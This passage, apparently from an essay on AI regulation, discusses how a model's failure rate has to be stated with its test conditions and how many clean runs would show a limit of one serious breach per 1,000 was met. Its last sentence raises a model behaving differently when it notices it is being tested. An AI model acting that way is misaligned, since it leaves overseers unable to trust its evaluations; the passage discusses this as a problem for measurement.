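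Such a statement has to specify the test conditions, including the instructions and the harness, because a single percentage for a model means very little without them. The statement is also too long for a petition or a headline, and people who want a ban or a pause need a word that others will recognise.

Regulators would also have to turn it into a limit, such as no more than one serious breach in 1,000 runs. To be 95% confident that a model met that limit, they would need about 3,000 runs without a serious breach. Even that would show little if the model behaved differently when it noticed it was being tested.
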